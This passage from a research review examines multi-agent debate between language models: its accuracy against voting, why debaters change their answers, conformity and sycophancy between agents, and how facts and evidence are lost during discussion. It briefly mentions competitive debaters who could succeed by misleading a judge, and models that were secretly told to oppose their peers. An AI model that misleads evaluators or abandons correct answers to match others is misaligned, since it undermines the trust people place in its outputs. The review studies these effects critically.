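Debate did win in a few cases. Teams of three strong models gained 0.4 points over voting, whereas some weaker teams lost two or three points. Debate was significantly ahead in one of 20 combinations of team type and test, by 2.8 points on MMLU, but with that many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found a large but isolated gain, in an experiment they ran only once. A group of Llama and Ministral instances scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard in debate and 50.0% in the reflection control, but on MMLU-Hard it scored 48.0% in debate and 54.5% in the control.

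In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that the debaters' instructions matter more than the exchange. Two different models had to decide whether a response from GPT-4 contained a mistake, and one of them also acted as judge. In competitive debates, each defended an assigned verdict, so a debater could succeed by misleading the judge. In consensus-seeking debates, based on the protocol of Du and colleagues, the models tended to drop disagreements that could have helped the judge. The researchers designed a collaborative version in which debaters quote evidence, concede good points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A program checks that the quotations are exact, and the debate takes place only if the models' first verdicts differ.

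They scored the verdicts with F2, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged responses that contain a mistake, with recall *R*, the share of mistaken responses that the verdict flags:

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

Over ten runs with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, collaborative debate scored 83.5, consensus-seeking debate 82.1 and competitive debate 62.1. GPT-4o mini alone scored 81.0. Collaborative debate also beat voting with the same budget, scoring 86.3 in a single run, while voting with up to 28 model calls leveled off at about 82.

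F2 gives recall more weight than precision, so a method can gain by flagging more responses. If 60% of responses contained a mistake, flagging every response would score 88. Collaborative debate's lead over a simple two-model vote shrank from 4.8 points on F2 to 2.0 on F1, which weights precision and recall equally. The choice of partner also mattered, since GPT-4o mini debating with the weaker Mistral Small scored 79.4, less than GPT-4o mini alone.

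On mathematics, the collaborative version had little advantage. With 16 calls, a pair of small models scored 90.6% on GSM8K, compared with 90.8% for a vote over samples from the better model. The pair did better on AIME 2024, 20.0% to 13.3%, but that is a difference of two problems out of 30.

### Debate and mixture-of-agents with a larger model

The strongest evidence against voting comes from Wunderlich and colleagues, who tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. They varied the number of debaters and rounds and estimated how long each setup would take to run, including the time needed to move the model's parameters through memory.

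They also tested *mixture-of-agents*, a method that replaces the final vote with a written synthesis. In the first layer, several instances answer separately. In each middle layer, every instance combines all the responses from the previous layer into a new one. In the last layer, a single instance combines the latest responses into the final answer. Unlike debate prompts, these prompts don't accumulate earlier rounds, so they stay about the same length as layers are added.

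| Method | Best setup within about 20 times the cost of one response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One response | | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 debaters, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 instances, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Voting leveled off at about ten samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest setup tested. Even a small version, with three initial answers and one synthesis, reached 70.1%.

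Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three points, which is larger than debate's 1.3-point lead over voting. The margin for a difference between methods may be smaller, because all the methods answered the same questions. If exactly one of two methods was right on 15% of the questions, the margin would be about 2.4 points. Debate's lead could then still be chance, while the 2.7-point lead of mixture-of-agents probably would not be. The table is also biased toward methods with more settings, because trying more combinations gives more chances of a lucky result. Debate and mixture-of-agents each have two settings, while voting has only the number of samples.

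### Why the studies disagree

Task difficulty is one possible reason. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted questions by how often a single response was right. With 15 to 20 times the computation, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones. These figures average over all the methods, including voting, so they show that extra computation helps more on hard questions, but not whether debate in particular does. Ferreira and colleagues found no advantage for debate on GPQA, and on MMLU-Pro voting scored two points higher than debate.

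Both studies used MMLU-Pro, so the difference between them probably has more to do with the models or the setup. A larger model may be better at recognizing a good argument, which would fit the small gain for Ferreira and colleagues' strongest teams. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is an exception, since debate only tied with voting in one study and did worse than the reflection control in another. Model size also matters more than any of these methods. On MMLU-Pro, every setup that Wunderlich and colleagues built from Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 53%, while a single response from the 70B model was correct 64.3% of the time.

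Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting when the budget is at most three times what one response uses. With a larger budget, more votes add little once the most common answer is clear, while debate can still change the answers. The best debate in their tests had four debaters and only two rounds. Ferreira and colleagues used a third of their responses on a third round, which added almost nothing.

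The studies also define cost differently. Measuring it by estimated running time relatively favors methods that read long prompts, because models read quickly. The same debate would be relatively more expensive for a user who pays for every token. Mixture-of-agents, which has the clearest lead, is not a debate in the usual sense. Its advantage may come from the written synthesis, which can combine parts of several responses, rather than from instances defending or revising their own answers.

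Averages can also hide a benefit on particular questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a three-sample vote with a debate between two instances and a moderator, with each method limited to 960 generated tokens. It tested two small models on GSM8K and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Debate was the best method in only one of the four model-dataset combinations, Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, where it scored 43.7% and the vote scored 40.3%. The table divides those 300 questions by how the three votes were split.

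| Votes | Questions | Vote right | Debate right | Wrong votes that debate corrected | Right votes that debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |
| Two to one | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
| Unanimous | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 | 18 |

Debate's net gain came entirely from questions where all three votes differed. Those questions have no majority answer for a vote to select, and few correct answers that debate could change to wrong ones. Hu and colleagues tried using debate only on those questions. This beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but both gains could be due to chance.

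The rule does not cover the other questions that debate corrected. Hu and colleagues state that 66% of the corrections replaced unanimous wrong votes, but their counts give 36%, or 17 of 47, because the 66% figure also includes two-to-one votes. More votes would be unlikely to fix the errors that all three samples shared. But debate also changed 18 unanimous right answers to wrong ones, and a program cannot use the vote count to distinguish the two kinds of question because the vote is unanimous in both.

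## Why do debating models change their answers?

A model might change its answer because another response exposes a mistake, or only because the rest of the group disagrees. It might also have changed its answer on a second attempt without seeing the other responses. The transcript rarely shows which cause applies, because the model writes a supporting argument in every case. To separate these causes, researchers alter the debate, for example by making a model answer before writing any reasoning.

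### Answers forced before any reasoning

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three open-weight models with about 8 to 10 billion parameters. Their 2,400 questions cover knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and whether to comply with risky requests. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. The other 700 include questions such as whether legislators should face term limits, where a change of answer shows influence but not error. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds. In a reflection control, the copies revised their answers alone, also for three rounds.

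The researchers took the responses in which a model had changed its answer. They gave the model the same prompt again, including the other debaters' responses, but made it choose an option immediately. If this forced answer matched the changed answer in the original response, the change had already appeared before the model wrote any reasoning. The table gives the share of changed answers that the forced answer matched.

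| Model | Debate | Reflection control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In debate, about half to two-thirds of answer changes were visible before the model started writing, whereas in the reflection control most appeared only after it had started. This gap remained on questions where answers changed in both conditions, averaging 41 points for Qwen, 16 for Llama and 36 for Gemma, so differences in which questions changed cannot fully explain it.

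The result shows that a debater's written reasoning can be coherent with its answer without being faithful, meaning that the reasoning supports the answer but did not lead to it. Suppose a debater answers 33 to the baker's problem and then reads two solutions that end in 15. It might then calculate 24 − 9 = 15 and answer 15, even though it would have given the same answer if forced to respond before writing any steps. When Batra and colleagues restored all the written reasoning before forcing an answer, the forced answer matched the written one for 87% to 97% of the changes in debate, so the new reasoning usually agrees with the new answer. The reasoning may also not mention the other debaters. In longer debates, only about a fifth of Qwen's responses referred to them, although this figure includes responses that kept the same answer.

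Calling these answers "already fixed" may overstate the result, because the forced answer is whichever option has the highest probability, however small its lead. Many of the questions have only two options, so a model that was still undecided after reading would match its later answer on about half of them. The rates for Llama and Gemma are close to half, so some of their changes may have been settled during writing. The difference from the reflection control still shows that reading the other responses moved the models before they wrote anything. Models rarely returned to their old answer while writing, since only 1% to 3% of the responses that kept the old answer had a different forced answer.

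Batra and colleagues ran two further controls, on Qwen only. In the first, they repeated the neutral filler "Let me work through this carefully" before the forced answer, to the length of the original reasoning. The rates barely changed in debate (62.9%) and fell somewhat in reflection (15.6%), so the number of tokens does not explain the gap. In the second, they inserted reasoning that Qwen had written for a different question, and the gap shrank from 43 points to 4.6.

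Batra and colleagues conclude that unrelated reasoning largely removes the effect. However, the gap between debate and reflection narrowed mainly because the reflection rate rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, while the debate rate fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%. The reflection rate may have risen because unrelated text weakens a model's tendency to repeat its earlier answer, and on a question with two options, a model that drops its earlier answer must choose the other one. The control shows that the forced answer depends on the text just before it, but it does not show that the other debaters' influence had disappeared.

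### What makes a message persuasive

To find out which parts of a message have an effect, Batra and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred another debater's answer, *Y*, to its own earlier answer, *X*:

margin = ln *p*(*Y*) − ln *p*(*X*)

They then removed parts of the message. For Qwen, the other debater's final answer alone raised the margin by 0.59, multiplying the odds of *Y* over *X* by 1.8. The reasoning without the final answer line raised it by 1.31, multiplying the odds by 3.7. Reasoning therefore accounted for 69% of the two effects combined in Qwen, and 60% in Gemma. Some of this may still come from the answer, because reasoning often reveals the conclusion before the last line.

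Who appears to have written a response also affects whether a model adopts its answer. When the researchers relabeled another debater's response as the model's own, without changing the wording, the odds that the model chose that response's answer rose two- to fourfold. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. A preference for text labeled as its own should make a model less likely to conform to other debaters.

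In a separate test, the prompt described the other debater as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how these descriptions changed the margin.

| Comparison | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of ordinary person | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Strong record instead of poor record | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
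| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

Track record influenced all three models more than credentials did. This is sensible, but the prompt was the models' only evidence of the track record, so a false claim of reliability would probably influence them just as much.

### More agreement, including on wrong answers

Compared with a vote over the first answers, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 for Llama, which could be chance. The vote used three responses and the debate used twelve, although Batra and colleagues call the vote compute-matched. The reflection control also used twelve responses. Debate clearly beat it only with Llama, whose accuracy fell when it revised its answers alone.

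The effect on agreement was larger. After debate, all three copies of Qwen gave the same wrong answer on 9.8% of questions, compared with 6.6% after reflection. For Llama, the figures were 19.2% and 11.8%. Across the three models, the rate was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than after reflection.

Debate mostly strengthened whichever answer already had the most support. When the first answers split two to one and the group later became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. When the original majority was wrong, groups of Qwen or Llama models unanimously settled on its answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama without communication.

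The researchers also estimated how many independent votes the three copies were equivalent to, using the formula that Hossain and colleagues applied to groups of judges. After twelve rounds on questions where the copies had initially disagreed, three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the reflection control. By then, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the control groups. Much of the difference in independent votes follows from this agreement, since debaters that give the same answer are right or wrong together. A program that uses agreement as a sign of confidence would do better to measure it before the debate starts.

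### Disagreement that leaves answers unchanged

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found models much less likely to change their answers. Groups of two or three models debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Some groups used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and others combined one of these with the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The prompt for each turn included an instruction to seek common ground, an instruction to stress-test the other's position, or no instruction about tone. The model replied, reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and gave its current answer.

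Tone had a large effect on reported agreement. Models strongly agreed in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones, depending on the group. A judge model that saw only the text of the exchange chose the same label 82% to 92% of the time, so the tone also affected what the models wrote. However, 92.2% to 96.6% of their final answers were the same as their initial ones.

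A model can dispute an argument and still share its conclusion. In one exchange, two models rejected the claim about university education, but one challenged two of the other's reasons. The second model accepted the criticisms, rewrote its reasons and kept its answer. Qian also secretly instructed some models to oppose the message they were answering. The models they opposed then reported mild disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7%, but changed their answers only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4%.

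These results are compatible with those of Batra and colleagues, partly because Batra and colleagues report a share of changed answers, while Qian reports a share of all answers. If five answers in 100 change, and three of those five are visible before the model writes anything, both findings hold.

Qian's models probably also had less reason to change. Without a tone instruction, they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they read, so most may have started with similar views. The subject matter alone cannot explain the difference, because in the study by Batra and colleagues, debate increased unanimity most on moral trade-offs and public policy, by 37 and 34 points for Qwen3.5-9B. Batra's debaters were small models that had to read the other responses and give a final answer. Qian's models were mostly larger, reasoned before each turn and had to reply to a particular message.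 Their tone instructions covered how to argue but not whether to reconsider. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

When a model in Qian's study strongly agreed with an objection to its position, it switched options in 55% to 100% of cases, though each kind of group had only 16 to 20 such cases. In one case, the other model had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first model had not taken into account.

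In a measurement similar to the forced-answer test, Qian also had the two open models choose an option right after reading a message, with their reasoning switched off. In 11 cases where a model went on to agree strongly with an objection, its old option still had an average probability of over 90% at that point. This might mean that larger models settle on an answer later, while they reason. But 11 cases is a small sample, and in some of them the model may have kept its old answer anyway.

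### Sycophancy between agents

Sycophancy usually means a model's tendency to agree with its user. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, apply the term to debaters that agree with one another at the expense of the task. They took questions on which the debaters first disagreed and at least one was right, and measured how often the debate ended without all of them giving the right answer. With two debaters, this happened on 55% to 63% of such questions from MMLU-Pro and 80% to 86% of those from CommonsenseQA. With three, the rates were 27% to 37% on MMLU-Pro and 43% to 52% on CommonsenseQA. The measure also counts debates that end in disagreement, so a high rate can come from debaters keeping wrong answers as well as from debaters abandoning right ones.

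Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy more directly by having GPT-5 mini rate how much each debater echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. Debaters with higher ratings abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90 across the CommonsenseQA setups. Part of that correlation comes from the rating method itself, because GPT-5 mini was instructed to look for debaters that changed their responses to match the others.

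The researchers also gave debaters one of eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that values harmony over accuracy. Pairs of peacemakers generally did worst, but the effect was small. Two copies of Qwen3-32B scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA across 45 combinations. The widest range in any setup was 5.9 points, which exaggerates the effect of the personas because it compares the best and worst of dozens of combinations.

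Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared votes before and after debate for ten groups made up of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Debate lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA for all ten groups and on MMLU for seven, but raised it on GSM8K for six. Overall, debaters changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite with 23 open models, so which change is more common depends on the models and tasks.

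Debaters in the study by Wynn and colleagues were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other debater shared it. If all the debaters are equally accurate and independent, switching to the majority's answer is a good policy because the majority is more likely to be right than a lone dissenter. The switches therefore don't necessarily show that the models favored agreement over accuracy. Following the majority fails when weak models outnumber a strong one. GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6% on MMLU, but its group with two copies of Mistral scored 65.8% before debate and 58.8% after.

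Wynn and colleagues tried to counter the pressure to agree by telling models to maximize a payoff that they would receive for each right answer. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers lost, and in many cases increased it. If a debater already follows the majority because the majority is usually right, this instruction would give it no reason to behave differently.

### Corrections in logic puzzles

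Debate seems to work better when a debater can check an argument for itself. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of the two is truthful. If Rachel and Violet are both knights, Olivia's statement is false, so Olivia cannot be a knight. A debater that has labeled all three as knights can confirm this mistake when another debater points it out.

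Groups of models first proposed a role for every character. They then argued about one character at a time, revised their answers and voted on each role. The table shows the share of puzzles in which every role was correct.

| Characters | One model: before | One model: after | Group: before | Group: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.3% | 77.1% | 17.3% | 69.3% |
| 6 | 27.1% | 55.6% | 6.0% | 46.7% |
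| 8 | 22.7% | 44.9% | 3.3% | 36.0% |

Before the debate, the groups scored well below the average of their own members, perhaps because voting on each role separately can combine parts of incompatible solutions. A supervisor model such as GPT-5 also broke ties in the final vote. Individual models' scores are therefore a fairer measure of the debate's effect, and they still rose by 22 to 42 points. However, the main results do not include a control in which models reflect on their answers without debating, and going through the characters one by one might also help a model working alone.

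Conformity cannot explain every change, because stronger models sometimes leave a wrong majority for the right answer. When they began a round in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended it with the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0% of the time. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of the groups.

Wu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of the arguments. Models that followed highly rated arguments were right over 90% of the time, while most of those that did not were right less than 55% of the time. This suggests the models benefited from good arguments, but a judge that can solve the puzzle will tend to rate arguments for the right answer higher.

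### Choosing what each debater reads

Another way to reduce conformity is to control which responses a debater sees. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, do this with a method called DEAR. After each round, a program measures how similar the debaters' conclusions and reasoning are. A small controller uses these similarities to select whose responses each debater reads next, and another adjusts how random that debater's sampling is. Training rewards the controllers when the group's final answer is right and leaves the language models unchanged. After training, the controllers work without an answer key.

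In one physics question, three debaters had to work out how many loops a diagram contained from a formula that included 1/(4π)⁶. Each loop contributes a factor of 1/(4π)², so the answer is three. One debater said three and the others said six. The controller kept the first debater from reading what the other two wrote for a round, and it reached three again. One of the two that had said six found its mistake in that round, and the other corrected itself in the next.

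The table compares ordinary debate with DEAR, using three copies of Qwen3-8B. "Right answers lost" is the share of right minority answers that changed to a wrong majority answer by the next round. "Wrong answers corrected" is the share of wrong minority answers that changed to a right majority answer. Both measures count only debaters that switched, unlike the conformity rates reported by Bertalanič and Fortuna. ARC-C contains school science questions.

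| Test | Right answers lost: debate | Right answers lost: DEAR | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Wrong answers corrected: DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
| MATH | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| ARC-C | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

With DEAR, the debaters also adopted right answers more often, so it did not simply make them less likely to change their answers. The individual rates are uncertain. Ordinary debate got only about 26 of the 400 GSM8K questions wrong, so a right debater probably rarely faced a wrong majority. The improvement on all four tests is stronger evidence than any one figure.

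The effect on accuracy varied by benchmark. DEAR scored 85.0% on MATH and 80.8% on TruthfulQA, compared with 75.8% and 70.5% for a vote over 16 samples. It was half a point ahead of the vote on GSM8K and 1.7 points behind on ARC-C.

The result depends on how a program chooses the responses. Another method in the comparison hid responses whose text the model predicted poorly. This raised the share of right answers lost from 51.4% to 70.9% on MATH and from 22.5% to 62.5% on ARC-C, possibly because fluent text can still be wrong.

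DEAR needs training questions with known answers, and it works best when those questions resemble the ones it will be used on. With GPT-4o mini on TruthfulQA, it scored 83.5% after training on science questions and 76.0% after training on mathematics, while ordinary debate scored 72.0%.

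## When debating models agree, do they agree on the reasons?

Debaters can give the same answer for different reasons, as samples 1 and 3 of the baker's problem do. Their agreement may also be weak evidence that the answer is right, because Batra and colleagues found that debate often reinforces the answer most of the group already favored, even when it is wrong. Three studies from 2026 therefore examine what the debaters write. One compares their reasons with one another, and the other two compare their responses with the evidence they received.

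### Comparing the reasons behind an answer

In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) used two sets of medical questions. MedQA has four options per question, and MedThink-Bench has three to ten. Three instances of Qwen2.5-72B answered about 500 questions from each set, read one another's responses and answered once more. In a control, three instances voted without exchanging responses. The researchers repeated the MedThink-Bench test with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 questions.

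They compared only debaters who had given the winning answer. A program split each response into steps, usually at numbered items or sentences, and removed the line with the final answer. It then looked for the closest match to each step in the other debater's response. If one response has steps *a*₁ to *a*ₖ and the other has steps *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, then

similarity = (1/*K*) Σₖ maxₗ cos(*a*ₖ, *b*ₗ)

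where *K* is the number of steps in the first response, and cos measures how close two steps are in meaning, with 1 for the same meaning. The program averages this over both directions. A second model, trained to detect contradictions, checks the matched steps, and the contradiction rate is the share of matches that it flags.

| | MedQA: contradictions | MedQA: similarity | MedThink: contradictions | MedThink: similarity |
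|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | 10.8% | 0.801 | 16.1% | 0.801 |
| Before debate | 10.4% | 0.801 | 14.4% | 0.801 |
| After debate | 3.5% | 0.787 | 5.4% | 0.769 |

After debate, the responses contradicted one another less but also had slightly less in common. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. They suggest that when debaters are under pressure to revise, they delete statements that conflict with the others' responses but do not replace them with shared reasons. In the extreme case, a debater adopts the majority's answer and writes no reasoning, as did 5.0% of the debaters who gave the winning answer on 100 MedThink questions.

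The prompts suggest a simpler explanation. The model was first instructed to think step by step, then to use the other responses and give its answer in a fixed format. The first instruction still applied, but a debater that returned only a letter was roughly following the second. Such prompts can vary a lot. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), the main debate prompt requires a short note on the most important agreement or disagreement before the answer, while an alternative version requires only the final solution.

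Shorter responses could produce the whole pattern in the table. They contain fewer statements that can conflict, and having fewer candidates for each match lowers the similarity score. Wang and Yang did not run a reflection control with the same second prompt, which would have shown how much of the change comes from reading other responses.

Missing data also affect the contradiction rate. The program could not compare reasons on about 15% of MedQA questions after debate, compared with 0.4% before it. Wang and Yang infer that no two debaters agreed on those questions. That is hard to reconcile with their reported accuracy of 84.2% on all 500 questions, because the debaters would have had to be right on 421 of the other 424. On many of the missing questions, the debaters probably agreed but gave no steps to compare. A separate comparison with experts' reasoning fails only when a response has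 no steps. It failed on 35 MedThink questions after ordinary debate and on none in any other condition.

If every step on the missing questions had been a contradiction, the rate after debate would be higher than in the independent vote, but this is an extreme assumption, especially for responses that contain no steps. If the missing questions had the same rate as the independent vote, the rates after debate would be 4.6% and 6.9%, still well below the control's.

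### How different were the reasons?

The drop in similarity was small for Qwen. On a score that combines similarity and contradictions, Qwen debaters were about as well aligned as independent voters on MedQA and 0.30 standard deviations less aligned on MedThink. For Llama, the MedThink gap was 1.32 standard deviations.

Three people with medical training also rated 50 pairs of responses from ordinary and structured debates, on a scale from 1 (the same answer for fundamentally different reasons) to 5 (nearly identical reasoning). Even the third of pairs with the lowest automatic scores had an average rating of 4.0, meaning the same core reasoning and key facts. So when debaters agreed and wrote out their reasons, those reasons seem to have mostly matched. The raters agreed closely with one another, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the automatic score (0.26). The automatic score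 was also high, between 0.83 and 0.95, for pairs of debaters who had chosen different answers, because their steps used similar medical vocabulary.

Low similarity is not always a fault, either. Samples 1 and 2 of the baker's problem reach 15 by different valid methods, which is better evidence for the answer than one method written twice. But Wang and Yang classify "complementary reasoning", different paths that do not contradict each other, as a severe failure. It accounts for 23 of the 50 correctly answered MedQA cases with the lowest similarity.

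Comparing the responses with expert criteria avoids this problem. For each MedThink question, clinicians had listed two to six points that good reasoning should include. The debaters' responses covered 87.4% of these points before debate and 80.2% after. Some of this drop may also come from shorter responses, but either way, a reader of the final responses misses relevant medical reasons that the earlier ones contained.

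### Making debaters state their grounds

Wang and Yang also tested a structured format they call the Grounded Debate Protocol. Each step must contain a falsifiable claim and a ground for it, such as a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the second round, debaters must also say whether they agree with, disagree with or extend the others' claims, and give a reason. Any disagreement must have its own ground. The prompt also tells debaters not to change their answers just because others disagree. The format needs no extra model calls and uses about 9% more tokens.

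With this format, similarity rose during the debate from about 0.84 to 0.91 on both sets of questions. Part of the rise is probably automatic, because a debater that has to respond to a claim usually repeats it. When Wang and Yang removed the labels "claim", "ground" and "stance", the format's advantage shrank by only 6% to 10%, but the repeated claims were still in the text.

The structured debates also contained more contradictions than ordinary ones, 9.8% on MedQA and 12.7% on MedThink. The researchers attribute this to the format, which they say exposes conflicts that vaguer text would hide. In one case, a 52-year-old man was in shock after bleeding from enlarged veins. Two of the three debaters wrote that blood vessel resistance falls in this kind of shock, when it actually rises to keep blood flowing to the organs. Both corrected themselves later in the same response and chose the right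 treatment, replacing the lost fluid and then treating the bleeding through an endoscope. A doctor could find the mistake by reading the stated claims, but not by counting the answers.

The format scored lower on accuracy than ordinary debate in all three comparisons, by 2.8 points on MedQA, 2.4 on MedThink with Qwen and 4 on MedThink with Llama, though none of the differences was statistically significant. It preserved more of the experts' points, covering 85.6% after debate. Wang and Yang recommend it as a way to audit and align reasoning rather than to improve accuracy.

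Requiring a ground for each claim does not ensure that the ground supports it. In sample 3 of the baker's problem, the numbers 6 and 9 both come from the question, and the mistake is to add them. *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (2026) makes the link between ground and claim explicit in its essay-scoring system. Separate instances supply a claim, its grounds, a warrant that explains why the grounds support the claim, and a rebuttal that describes when the claim would fail. A fifth instance then gives the score.

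### Facts that disappear during a discussion

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether an exchange makes debaters drop evidence. They took moral dilemmas and news stories, broke each into short facts, and marked those that could change a reader's judgment. Each debater received some of the facts and an assigned position, yes or no. After each of three rounds, a judge model checked which facts still appeared in the responses.

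By the last round, between 22% and 73% of the important facts had disappeared from every debater's response, depending on the model, the subject and who read whom. The losses were largest with GPT-4.1. When its debaters discussed news stories and each read all the others' responses, the groups lost 67.8% of the important facts, compared with 19.2% when the same model went through three rounds without any exchange. This control is the best evidence in the three studies that debaters leave out facts because they read other responses, and not only because they rewrite their own repeatedly.

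A fact missing from the last response may still have influenced the answer, and even a good summary omits some facts. To test whether losing facts matters, Wan and colleagues used moral dilemmas that a single model judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, the group misjudged 19.2% of them. Lost evidence may not explain all these errors, because the debaters started with only some of the facts and an assigned position.

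Telling debaters to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but did little to preserve facts. A team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the important facts about news stories, compared with 35.7% for a team of three GPT models. Mixing models probably had little effect of its own, because teams made up of copies of a single model kept 32% (GPT-4.1), 65% (Gemini 3) and 72% (Qwen 3.5), an average of about 56%.

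### Scoring claims against the evidence

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, argues that debate often preserves accuracy while weakening the connection between reasoning and evidence. The main experiment used GPT-4o to judge 300 scientific claims from a collection called SciFact, which pairs each claim with passages from research abstracts. To measure the connection, a model splits the reasoning into *N* separate claims. Each claim *c*ᵢ then receives a score against the passages *e*:

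*s*ᵢ = maxₑ [similarity(*c*ᵢ, *e*) × verified(*c*ᵢ, *e*)]

evidence score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ

The verified term is 1 if another model finds that the passage implies the claim, and 0 if not. Suppose a response makes four claims, and the passages imply two of them, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6. The score is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.35, close to the average for a single response in Shin's experiment. The table gives seven of the 16 conditions.

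| Condition | Accuracy | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 58.8% | 0.349 |
| SocraSynth, a multi-round debate | 48.1% | 0.213 |
| Debate with retrieved evidence | 49.4% | 0.204 |
| DebateCV, a debate designed for checking claims | 51.7% | 0.200 |
| Debate ending in a majority vote | 53.6% | 0.006 |
| Self-questioning without rereading the evidence | 35.3% | 0.308 |
| Questioning with checks against the evidence | 48.2% | 0.343 |

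Shin's main example is DebateCV, which kept 88% of the single response's accuracy, a loss of seven percentage points. The evidence score fell by much more, 43%.

The most extreme result is the majority vote's score, which was 1.7% of the single response's, but it does not show how debate affects reasoning. Shin describes the output of this condition as a verdict of about 30 characters. Such a label contains no reasons to compare with the passages, so *N* is zero and the average is undefined unless the program sets it to zero by convention. The score would be the same even if the debaters' reasoning had been well supported, because the program discarded that reasoning. A vote over independent samples would also score near zero if the program kept only the winning label.

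The lower scores of SocraSynth and DebateCV are more informative because these methods produce arguments, but the scores may still overstate the effect of the exchange. SocraSynth scored 0.156 in the first round, 0.125 in the fourth and 0.131 in the fifth. The first-round score was already less than half that of the single response, and Shin treats that round as coming before the first exchange of arguments. Single-round scores may not be fully comparable with the others, since the whole debate scored higher than any of these rounds. But they suggest that much of the gap comes from how the method asks models to argue, and less from reading each other's arguments.

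The score also falls when a response adds true background facts that the passages do not contain. FActScore, an established measure of factual accuracy, ranked the two conditions in the opposite order, with 0.59 for SocraSynth and 0.32 for the single response. Added background facts do not affect a separate measure, the share of the supplied evidence that a response cites. That share was 62% for the single response and 50% for SocraSynth, so the debates did use less of the evidence. The effect on the evidence score was much smaller on FEVER, a set of claims about facts in Wikipedia, at 0.09 standard deviations compared with 1.12 on SciFact.

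Shin planned to test the evidence score against human ratings. Ten people rated 30 items in Korean, and three people rated 200 items in English. Their agreement on how faithful the reasoning was to the evidence was at most 0.018, barely above chance, so Shin did not calculate the planned correlation, and the score has no human ratings to support it. Shin concludes that human ratings of this kind are too unstable to serve as a standard, but the disagreement could also mean that the instructions were unclear. Wang and Yang's raters agreed closely on a different question, whether two responses gave the same reasons.

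### When the theorem applies

Shin also offers a mathematical reason to expect the loss. Let *E* be the evidence and *O*ᵗ all the debaters' messages in round *t*. The mutual information *I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ) measures how much the messages reveal about the evidence. If debaters in each round see only the previous round's messages, then

*I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ⁺¹) ≤ *I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ)

This follows from a standard result called the data processing inequality. Suppose the evidence describes a trial with 40 patients, and the first message mentions only "a small trial". A debater that reads only this message cannot recover the number 40, and the same is true of anyone who reads only that debater's reply.

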